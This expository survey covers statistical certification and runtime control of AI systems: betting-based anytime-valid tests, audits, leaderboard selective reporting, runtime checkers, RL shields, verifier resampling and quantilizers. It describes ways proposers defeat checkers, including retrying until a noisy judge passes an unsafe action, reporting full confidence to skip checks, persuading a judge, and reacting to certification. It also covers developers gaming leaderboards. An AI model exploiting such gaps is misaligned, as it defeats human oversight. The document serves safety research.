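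Experimenters often break such conditions. Of 40 cancer trials in Pocock's survey, 33 had some interim analysis, but of the 38 investigators who reported whether they had a stopping rule, 22 had none. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. They argue that disapproving of this practice has achieved little and that researchers need methods that allow it.

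### A bet that can stop at any time

Their methods treat a test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1, can't go into debt, and never gets odds better than fair. If M_t is the gambler's wealth after t bets, then M₀ = 1, M_t is never negative, and given any history the expected value of M_t is at most M_{t−1}. *Ville's inequality* states that for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(there is a t with M_t ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ.

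With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20.

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, or after T bets at the latest. No bet raises the expected wealth, so the expected wealth when the gambler stops is at most 1. It is also at least 1/δ times the probability of reaching the target, because the gambler has at least 1/δ after reaching the target and at least 0 otherwise. The probability of reaching the target is therefore at most δ. This holds for every T, so it also holds without a time limit.

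Ville's inequality gives a simultaneous guarantee from a condition that holds at each step, given every history. The lemma in the first section also used such a condition, but its bound was the sum of the risks of all the rounds. The bound in Ville's inequality is still δ after a million bets, because its condition limits average wealth instead of the chance of harm in each round.

Inderjeet Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a bet of this kind to certify that a failure rate is below some level q. The tester chooses a lower rate p₀ that a good model might have, starts with a wealth of 1, and multiplies it by

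- (1 − p₀)/(1 − q) after a safe response,
- p₀/q after an unsafe response.

Each factor is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at rate p₀ divided by its probability at rate q. If r is the probability of an unsafe response given the history, the expected factor is

1 − (r − q)(q − p₀) / (q(1 − q)),

which is at most 1 whenever r is at least q. So if the model's failure rate is q or higher, the tester is betting at odds no better than fair and reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The tester can check the wealth after every case and certify the model as soon as it reaches 1/δ.

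For example, let q be 10 percent, p₀ 2 percent and δ 0.05. A safe response multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, and an unsafe one divides it by five. After 35 safe responses in a row the wealth is 19.7, and after 36 it is 21.4, so the tester can stop. It takes about 19 safe responses to offset an unsafe one. The table compares this with a conventional test that fixes the number of cases and the number of unsafe responses allowed.

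| Unsafe responses | Cases needed, number fixed in advance | Cases needed, likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |
| 3 | 76 | 95 |

The conventional test appears to require fewer cases, but a tester must choose one of its rows before starting. Suppose the tester instead plans 29 cases, sees an unsafe response, and extends the test to 46, then to 61 and 76 if necessary. A model with a failure rate of exactly 10 percent passes at the first stage with probability 4.7 percent. Its chance of passing by some stage rises to 7.2 percent with one extension, 9.0 percent with two, and 10.3 percent with three. Under the likelihood-ratio test, the tester can move down the rows freely, and the total chance of passing stays below 5 percent.

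The choice of p₀ affects how many cases the test needs but not its validity. With p₀ = 0, a run of 29 safe responses is enough, as in the conventional test, but a single unsafe response permanently reduces the wealth to zero. With p₀ = 2 percent, a model with a 2 percent failure rate needs about 60 cases on average. The wealth tends to grow for any model with a failure rate below about 5 percent, so the certificate rules out a failure rate of 10 percent but doesn't establish a rate of 2 percent. A model with a rate of 8 percent will probably never pass, even though it meets the standard.

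Testing for rare harms takes many more cases. If q is 0.1 percent and p₀ is 0.02 percent, the tester needs 3,743 safe responses in a row. Detecting small differences also takes many cases, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Singh calculates that distinguishing a rate of 45 percent from 46 percent takes about 22,942 cases on average, at stricter error levels than in the example.

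The same betting method can produce an interval for the failure rate. The tester bets against every possible rate at once and keeps each rate for which the wealth has never reached 1/δ. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as valid at every sample size simultaneously. Each interval is wider than the usual one for the same sample size, but the tester can stop at any point without invalidating the interval.

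### Betting against AI models

Several recent evaluations of AI models use such bets. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) bet that a model has a weakness. In their experiments, a weakness is a group of inputs that makes up at least 5 percent of all cases and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold. The auditor picks a group, draws a case from it, and gains wealth when the model gets it wrong. If the model has no such weakness, no group offers favorable odds, so the auditor may choose each group after studying all earlier results.

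Suppose the threshold is 83 percent and the auditor finds a group on which the model is right 60 percent of the time. A bet tuned to that rate multiplies the wealth by 2.35 for each wrong answer and by 0.72 for each right one, and the wealth reaches 20 after a little over 20 cases on average. Zhou and colleagues used the 83 percent threshold to audit a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time, but agreement in its 28 categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to draw most of its cases from those with low agreement.

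To interpret an audit that finds no weakness, Zhou and colleagues set up a separate bet against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find one within a budget of m cases. They prove that no test valid at every stopping time can refute this claim before the m-th case with probability greater than its error probability, because the auditor might still improve. A pass therefore applies to this auditor's strategy and is little evidence of whether a better one would find a weakness. In simulations with GPQA, a set of science questions, weak strategies fixed in advance often passed models that had a weakness. A pass shows that there is no weakness, in the limit of a large budget, only if the auditor is certain to find any existing weakness eventually.

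Cost is another reason to want such tests. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of how AI models read stock-price charts, points out that each query costs money and that testers often stop early because a budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model. Its sequential test bets on whole episodes instead of individual comparisons, because comparisons within an episode depend on one another, so the odds on the next one might no longer be fair. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon different betting tests stop.

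*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), which applies the idea to a single long response. A second model scores the response after each step. The monitor tracks how many times likelier the scores so far are if the final answer will be wrong than if it will be right, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/δ. If the answer will be right, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ. But the monitor has to estimate both likelihoods from past examples, so this guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those examples.

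### The best of 27 variants

Ville's inequality protects a tester who decides when to stop testing one model, but it doesn't protect against a developer who tests many models and reports the best. Suppose 27 variants all have a failure rate of 10 percent, and each takes its own test at δ = 0.05. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75 percent. The tester can correct for this with a union bound, which raises the required wealth from 20 to 540. A variant with no failures then passes after 74 responses instead of 36. The tester can do this only if the developer discloses all 27 attempts.

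*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found undisclosed attempts on this scale at Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. Users enter a prompt, see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. The study used about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

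Some providers could test several variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues sampled comparisons on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Academic laboratories had no private variants in this period. Each score contains random error, so the highest of several tends to be too high even if each is correct on average.

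To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unsurprising because each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If these margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

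In practice, variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one also finds a better model. New votes on the chosen variant would be fresh randomness and would separate the real improvement from the luck. The union bound is an alternative that needs no new votes, but with 27 variants it widens each margin from about 21 points to about 33.

New votes from the same users would not reveal whether a developer had tailored a model to those users' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from 0 to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Developers also collect such data when they test private variants on Chatbot Arena.

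Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every submitted score permanently and limit the number of variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, but their statistical argument for disclosure doesn't depend on that affiliation.

### How harmful is ordinary reuse?

Developers also reuse benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, for years. Each result guides the next attempt, so the questions are persistent randomness. The lower bounds for adaptive queries show how badly an analyst can overfit a fixed sample, but older studies found that ordinary researchers overfit far less than this worst case. Researchers built new test sets to replicate ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that had guided work on image recognition for years. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts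 that accuracy fell noticeably on the new test sets, but improvements on the old test set largely carried over. If the improvements had come from fitting accidents of the old test set, they should have disappeared on the new ones. A meta-analysis of machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These studies date from 2019, before today's language models, but some of the reasons for their results, such as the size of the test, are general. With 50,000 cases, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good models would score about 0.4 points too high. With 200 cases, it would score about 6 points too high. Chatbot Arena had a similar problem because the errors in its scores were larger than the gaps between neighboring models.

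When models make similar predictions, a developer also has less noise to exploit, even by accident. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Mania and colleagues that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the cases where one is right and the other is wrong. If there are 10,000 cases and 4 percent are of this kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. For two unrelated models that are each right 80 percent of the time, it would be about 0.57 percentage points.

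Another explanation is based on counting bits, like the bound for an agent that learns only an s-bit message. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed asking how long a description of a model a referee would need if the referee knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set. If 100 bits are enough, the union bound covers 2¹⁰⁰ possible models, and with probability at least 95 percent, all of their scores on 50,000 cases are within 2.7 points of their true accuracy. The bound depends on the length of the description, not on the number of earlier attempts. This matters for AI agents that do machine-learning research, the subject of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, because an agent can make far more attempts than a person.

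Such arguments weaken when a benchmark reports more information. A leaderboard with one score reveals little if developers react only to clear improvements on the previous best. If each record must beat the last by at least one percentage point, there can be at most 100 records, much as a rounded count in a growing stream can change only a limited number of times. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks with d separate criteria, where users can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. The number of noticeably different weightings grows exponentially with d, and each can have its own series of records.

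The paper proves that the test-set size needed for valid reuse has a sharp transition. Between the two regimes, the extra test data that adaptivity requires grows exponentially with d, up to constants in the exponent and logarithmic factors. Its controlled trials on four language-model benchmarks are also a reason to re-examine the reassuring explanation. Language-model developers often publish results on many tasks, so the older studies of a single accuracy score are weak evidence about those results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* adds that developers commonly use the test set to choose a model's training settings, so even a single published score is the result of a search.

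### Certificates and later behavior

Even a large, unused test set with a valid stopping rule measures performance only under the conditions of the test. Defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks have done far worse against attackers who adapted to those defenses. Inderjeet Singh proves that a valid certificate issued before deployment does not bound later behavior that depends on the certification.

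This is consistent with Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate stays at q or above throughout the test but does not constrain the failure rate afterwards. A larger test or a smaller δ strengthens only the claim about the test period.

A bound on later harm requires a monitor that keeps observing the system after deployment and can permanently withdraw its certificate. Singh proves that, with such a monitor, the number of harmful events beyond a set rate grows at most like the square root of the number of tasks, up to logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 tasks, that is on the order of 100 excess events, before constants and logarithms. The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so it also covers systems that react to the monitor.

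## Runtime checks on the actions an AI agent proposes

A runtime check acts before harm occurs, unlike a monitor that counts harmful events afterward. An untrusted *proposer*, such as a language model or a learned controller, suggests each action, and the system carries it out only if a *checker* admits it. If the checker rejects the action and the proposer offers no acceptable alternative, control passes to a *fallback*, a simple mode of operation that engineers have verified separately, such as bringing a vehicle to a stop. Control engineers have used a version of this design, called Simplex, since the 1990s.

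Runtime assurance is appealing because all the safety evidence concerns the checker and the fallback, so a developer could replace the proposer without redoing the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true and show that a common way of certifying checkers isn't enough to make it true.

### Trying until something passes

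Suppose a checker wrongly admits each unsafe action with probability 5 percent, and a planner submits candidates one at a time until one passes. In Wan and colleagues' example, every candidate is unsafe. The safety of each depends on a separate hidden quantity, which the checker measures with independent noise. The chance that at least one of k unsafe candidates passes is 1 − 0.95^k, or 0.40 for 10 candidates and 0.92 for 50. The planner does not have to be adversarial for this to happen, since planners ordinarily retry after a rejection.

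The 5 percent error rate doesn't determine how the errors are related, and they may not be independent. If one bad sensor reading causes all of them, the checker admits either every unsafe candidate or none, and the agent gains nothing by retrying. At the other extreme, the errors are mutually exclusive. Each bad reading then lets exactly one unsafe candidate through, so the chance that any gets through is the sum of the individual error probabilities.

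| Candidates | Identical errors | Independent errors | Mutually exclusive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 (from 20 candidates on) |

The same error rate for single candidates can therefore lead to a total failure rate of 5 percent or to certain failure. That error rate is a fixed-sequence guarantee for a sequence of one action, but the planner chooses what to execute after seeing verdicts that depend on the checker's random errors.

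Even a planner with only one action to propose can exploit a checker that makes new random draws for each verdict, by resubmitting the action until it passes. For example, a language-model judge that samples its answers may reject an action four times and accept it on the fifth. Fresh randomness doesn't prevent this, because each draw gives the action another chance to pass. Storing the first verdict and returning it for identical proposals would stop this attack, but not one that varies the proposal slightly.

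### The worst proposer

Wan and colleagues look at the whole set of actions that the checker would admit at a given moment. They call an action *viable* in a state if it meets the safety requirement and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. "Unsafe" will mean "not viable" here. Let B be the event that the admitted set contains at least one unsafe action. For a single decision, their Theorem 1 states that

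max over all proposers of P(the system executes an unsafe proposal) = P(B).

The maximum is taken over proposers, including those that know the true state, the admitted set and the noise in the checker's measurements.

1. No proposer can exceed P(B). The system executes a proposal only if the admitted set contains it. If that proposal is unsafe, the admitted set contains an unsafe action, so B has occurred.
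2. One proposer reaches P(B). It inspects the true state and the admitted set. If the set contains an unsafe action, it proposes that action, and the system executes it. Otherwise it proposes some default action. The checker either admits the default, which must then be safe, or rejects it and engages the fallback. This proposer therefore gets an unsafe proposal executed exactly when B occurs.

A guarantee that covers every proposer must limit P(B), which is the simultaneous guarantee applied to one decision. When errors are independent across 50 candidates, P(B) is 0.92, even though the checker looks good on each candidate separately.

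A real planner usually can't see the true state and may do much less damage than the worst one, especially if safe candidates are plentiful and pass early. But a developer who wants to install any future model without a new safety argument can't justify assuming this. The equality also concerns only whether unsafe proposals are executed, not whether they cause harm. An action outside the viable set lacks a safety certificate but may still be harmless.

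### A whole run, and ways around the checker

The second part of Theorem 1 covers T decisions. Let B_t be the event B at decision t, and suppose its probability is at most α_t given any history that any proposer could bring about. Let η bound the probability that the engineers' own safety case fails, meaning that harm occurs even though the system executed only viable actions and engaged the fallback only when it was able to take over. Then for every proposer,

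P(harm during the run) ≤ α₁ + … + α_T + η.

Harm requires that some B_t occurs or that the safety case fails, because otherwise each step either executes a viable action or hands over to a fallback that can handle the situation. The union bound adds the probabilities of these failures. With α_t = 10⁻⁵, a thousand decisions and η = 0.001, the bound is 1.1 percent. The proof assumes nothing about how the proposer behaves, so the bound holds even if someone swaps the model mid-run. A bad proposer still reduces performance, because the system keeps falling back.

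All this depends on a *no-bypass* assumption, which is that the system executes only proposals in the admitted set and the proposer has no other way to act. If the proposer can reach the controls directly, even occasionally, nothing limits how often those direct actions are unsafe.

The checker itself can also allow bypasses. If a rule waives the check whenever the model reports high confidence, a model that always reports full confidence is never checked. Information from the model is harmless if it can only shrink the set of actions the checker admits, as when the checker considers only the actions that the model suggests. A judge that reads an agent's explanation of its action is a harder case, since the judge's error bound would have to hold for every explanation the agent could write.

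Wan and colleagues analyze one checker on one channel to the controls, and warn that several checkers on separate channels would need a new analysis. An AI agent with a browser, a command line and an email account may well have several such channels.

### Estimating the state first

To keep P(B) small when there are millions of possible actions, Wan and colleagues recommend using statistics only to estimate the state. The checker first computes a *confidence set*, a set of states that contains the true one with high probability. It then admits an action only if the action is viable in every state in that set. Whenever the set contains the true state, every admitted action is viable, and B can't occur.

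For example, suppose a delivery robot measures its distance to an obstacle with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 meter. It reads 20 meters and subtracts a margin of 1.64 meters, which is too small only 5 percent of the time. The checker allows every speed from which the robot can stop within the remaining 18.36 meters. Every check uses the same measurement, so however many speeds the planner submits, an unsafe one can pass only if the margin was too small. If each check had a separate error, submitting more speeds would give an unsafe one more chances to pass.

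If the check is a deterministic computation, it adds no errors of its own. Let Γ bound the probability that the true state is ever outside the confidence set during the run. The bound on harm is then Γ + η, with no sum over decisions. The confidence set must be valid simultaneously at all times, like the intervals for testers who choose when to stop.

Two mistakes can undo this. The first is treating separate intervals for each coordinate as a joint confidence set. If a state has 13 coordinates with independent errors, thirteen 95 percent intervals all contain the true values only 51 percent of the time. By the union bound, extending each interval 2.89 standard errors either way instead of 1.96 restores 95 percent joint coverage. The second mistake is overlooking that the proposer's actions affect what the sensors observe. The confidence set must be valid whichever of those actions are executed.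 Hard limits on sensor error ensure this, but a set estimated from one controller's past runs may not be valid when a different proposer chooses the actions.

### When two states look alike

A cautious checker may end up refusing almost everything, and Theorem 2 gives a lower limit on this cost. Take an action that is safe in state x and unsafe in state x′, and define three quantities:

- α is the probability that the admitted set contains an unsafe action when the state is x′.
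- β is the probability that the checker refuses the action when the state is x.
- d is the *total variation distance* between the checker's observations in the two states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one observable event.

Then α + β + d ≥ 1. The checker admits the action with probability at most α in x′ and at least 1 − β in x. Its decision depends only on what it observes and on its own coin tosses, so these two probabilities differ by at most d. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + d.

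Suppose a robot wants to enter a corridor where someone may be standing. If the corridor is empty, a sensor confirms this 30 percent of the time and otherwise gives an unclear reading. If someone is there, the reading is always unclear, so d = 0.3. If α is at most 1 percent, the theorem implies that the checker must refuse at least 69 percent of entries into an empty corridor. The best checker admits every confirmed case and 1 percent of the unclear ones, and so refuses 69.3 percent.

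If no possible reading differs between the two states, d stays at zero no matter how many readings there are. For linear measurements with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that d grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of readings.

The theorem applies to every checker but doesn't rule out safe operation. Engineers can sometimes exclude the dangerous state beforehand, for instance by fencing off the corridor. The robot may also have an action that is safe in both states, such as waiting at the entrance.

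### Shields in reinforcement learning

By 2017, researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, were already building checkers that compute the whole set of safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a checker a *shield*. Its example is a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters before the valve can close.

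An algorithm finds such rules by combining the safety requirement with a rough model of the environment into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In this game, the environment can make any move the model permits. The algorithm finds the states from which the system can avoid failure forever and allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep it in those states. The guarantee involves no probabilities, so it holds for any learning algorithm, provided the model includes everything the real environment can do.

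An agent can send the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first one it allows. The same procedure defeated the checker with a 5 percent error rate, but it is safe here because the allowed set contains no unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent trained with a shield that corrects its choices may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

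In a random environment, almost every action carries some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore blocks an action only if it raises the probability of a violation by more than a threshold compared with the safest action. This rule doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because even the safest action may be dangerous and the agent can add risk up to the threshold at every step. The calculation also assumes that the agent will act safely later on, which it may not do. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that obeys such a shield can still reach a state in which no action meets the safety standard, and that the shield then allows any action whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

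In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) replace the relative threshold with an absolute limit λ on each action's risk, calculated as if the safest possible actions follow it. They prove that under any policy that obeys the shield, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, perceives its state correctly and never runs out of allowed actions. The same formula applies to retries with independent errors. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 65 percent after 10 steps and 96 percent after 30. A shield that looks further ahead doesn't improve this bound.

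*RECREG* (2026) avoids the problem by setting a risk budget for the whole run. Each step has its own risk limit, and the limits can add up to at most the permitted total. For example, limits of 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, halving each time, never exceed 1 percent in total. The union bound then covers runs of any length, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the start.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the agent divide its risk budget unevenly among possible next states. Suppose the agent has 4 percent left and takes an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. It may assign 8 percent to the first state and nothing to the second, as long as it can continue from the second without risk. The average must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than the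 lowest risk achievable from it.

An unsafe state has a risk of 100 percent, so the agent can enter it only with a budget of 100 percent. If the budget starts at 4 percent and never rises on average, whatever the history, then by Ville's inequality it reaches 100 percent with probability at most 4 percent under every policy. The probability of entering an unsafe state is therefore also at most 4 percent. The method requires the exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, which engineers may know for a water tank but seldom for a street with pedestrians.

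### Filters calibrated on one policy

Without such a model, engineers can estimate a filter's reliability from trial runs. *Conformal prediction* methods use past errors to bound the next one, provided the next case comes from the same distribution as the past ones. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses them to certify a filter for a self-driving car that meets a person crossing the road. The car infers whether the person is walking or riding a Segway and where they are heading, and guards only against movements consistent with those inferences. In the simulations, the person follows a policy that was trained to cause collisions and learned to move in ways that keep the car uncertain.

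In 20,000 simulated encounters, the filter failed 438 times. This certifies a safety level of 97.34 percent, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the trial runs were misleadingly good. The car had misjudged the person's possible movements in 475 encounters, and the filter failed in 338 of these. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognize starting situations in which the inference is likely to fail, and handed those situations to the driver or a backup filter. In 20,000 new simulations of the remaining situations, the filter failed 107 times, which raised the certified level to 99.21 percent.

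In the notation of the first section, this certificate bounds P(bad(π)) for one policy π. That policy may react to anything it observes, but the certificate doesn't cover any other policy. Hu says the guarantee holds for the fixed opponent in the simulations, and expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures, which is plausible but an empirical expectation. A new planner could also lead the car into situations that were rare in the trials. Wan and colleagues cite Hu's method as an example of a certificate that doesn't extend to arbitrary proposers.

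Acting on the calibration can make it invalid. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a robot that watches pedestrians and calculates how much distance to keep from them. When the robot keeps that distance, the pedestrians walk differently, so the calculation no longer fits. Recalculating the distance changes the robot's behavior again. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023), which proposed an earlier filter, assumed that the distribution of movements stays the same between training and use, although its experiments did check for a shift.

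The simplest fix is to freeze the whole controller, including the filter, and calibrate it on its own runs, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does. Any later adjustment requires new data or a bound on how much it changes the outcomes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses such a bound, adding a margin to the old threshold that grows with the difference between the old and new policies.

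*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original promise because its method accepts any untested policy. The method uses data from a policy known to be safe to limit how far the new policy's behavior may depart from that of the safe one.

Scarbro and colleagues combine conformal prediction with a shield for an airplane that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network produces a set of possible positions, and the shield allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them, much as in Wan and colleagues' design. Raising the coverage of these sets above 95 percent reduced failures but left the plane with no allowed action much more often, the kind of drawback that Theorem 2 describes. The calibration data come from a plane that acts at random without a shield. A shielded plane visits different positions, so Scarbro and colleagues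 leave a formal guarantee as an open problem.

### Resampling against imperfect tests

Nobody can list all the correct programs for a task in advance, so checks on a language model's output usually judge one candidate at a time. Developers often let a model generate answers until one passes. This is safe with a proof checker, because a wrong proof never passes, but unit tests and language-model judges let some wrong answers through.

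*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the consequences on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Models could retry until a program passed the original tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests then determined whether it was correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some weaker models therefore couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, even with unlimited retries.

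The share of passing programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. Models solved easy tasks early, so later attempts were mostly at hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that experiment. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

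Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this process. Suppose each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, and the check accepts correct candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If candidates are independent given the task, the probability of submitting a correct answer within N attempts is

(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + f(1 − p).

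With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a single attempt leads to a wrong submission 7 percent of the time. With unlimited attempts, this rises to only 21 percent, because a correct answer often passes first and ends the search. If the model can't solve the task at all, only a wrong answer can end the search. The probability of submitting one within N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which for f = 0.05 gives Wan and colleagues' 0.40 and 0.92. Such tasks are common in Iyengar's data, where Llama-3-8B, a small model, almost never solved 44 of 128 mathematics problems.

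Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, with verdicts from eight language-model judges. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15 percent of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight. The actual share was a third. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of the verdict from one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On the science questions in GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

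A checker's error rate can also change when someone replaces the model. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time, and all of its correct programs and 31 percent of its wrong ones pass, about 3 percent of its passing programs are wrong. For a weak model that is right 10 percent of the time, with 1.5 percent of its wrong programs passing, the figure is about 12 percent. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so an error rate measured on older models' wrong programs is a poor guide to how often wrong programs from today's models will pass the same tests.

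For reward models, which score each answer, Iyengar found that this effect disappeared when the passing score was adjusted separately for each model. Pass-or-fail tests can't be adjusted this way. In either case, the developer has to measure the checker again whenever the model changes, which the design was meant to avoid.

Strict checks have a drawback here too, because they can reject correct solutions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, this reduced the share of problems an agent solved with one attempt from 32.5 percent to 25.1 percent. In this experiment, a strict check was worthwhile only when the agent had at least four attempts.

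Measuring a low error rate takes many cases. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that a language-model judge passed 10 percent of failed attempts in a test with only 20 tasks. Showing that the rate is at most 5 percent would take about 59 separate failed tasks, with the judge passing none of them. Even then, an agent with 50 attempts could exploit the remaining errors. For the union bound to keep the chance of passing any failed attempt at or below 5 percent, the error rate per attempt would have to be at most 0.1 percent. Showing that would take about 3,000 failed tasks, again with none passed.

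## Quantilizers, counterfactual oracles and Bayesian bounds on harm

A developer who installs a new model may have to measure its checker again, but some theoretical designs try to limit harm without such measurements. A quantilizer samples its actions from a trusted distribution. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when a random event hides its answer. A Bayesian guardrail estimates risk from random data and blocks an action if any plausible theory implies that it is too risky. Each guarantee depends on who sees the random element and when.

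### The cost bound for quantilizers

A maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest score, can do great damage if the score leaves out something its designers care about. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* instead samples from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution D over actions, ranked by expected score. D might be the distribution of actions a person would take. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer's behavior as a compromise between a human's and a maximizer's.

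The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1 again. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability.) So its probability Q(a) of taking action a is at most D(a)/q, and for every cost function c that is never negative,

Σ_a Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a D(a) · c(a).

The designers don't need to know c. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this bound has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The bound has to cover costs that fall on a single action, so any such rule must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. The expected score is highest when the rule gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, as the quantilizer does.

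Suppose D makes 10,000 actions equally likely and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then picks each of the 100 best actions with probability 1/100. An opponent who knows the algorithm puts a penalty of 1 on one action before the draw. The expected penalty is 0.0001 under D and at most 0.01 under the quantilizer. A maximizer could incur the full penalty, because the opponent can predict its action. If the opponent instead sets the penalty after seeing the sampled action, the quantilizer's expected penalty is 1.

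The inequality still holds under this attack. An opponent who reacts to actions follows some rule, so we can define c(a) as the cost of a after the opponent's reaction. If the opponent penalizes every action it sees, c(a) is 1 for every action, the expected cost under the trusted distribution is also 1, and the bound of 100 is true but useless. The designers make a mistake if they take the figure of 0.0001 from records of people whom nobody was attacking. Policy regret addresses the same problem for bandits.

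### Quantilizers that see the environment's draws

The cost bound still holds if the quantilizer observes random draws that decide which actions are harmful, because it applies to any ranking of the actions, including one based on those draws. Suppose D is independent of the draws and each fixed action sequence fails with probability at most δ. Then a quantilizer that samples whole sequences fails with probability at most δ/q, even if it has seen all the draws before choosing.

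In the ten-coin game, for example, suppose D chooses ten bits at random, and the agent sees all ten coins and scores each list of bits by its number of matches. A maximizer always plays the matching list, which causes harm, while a 0.01-quantilizer plays it with probability 100/1024, or about 10 percent. The factor 1/q has the same role as 2^s for an agent that learns s bits about the draws, so q = 0.01 corresponds to about 6.6 bits.

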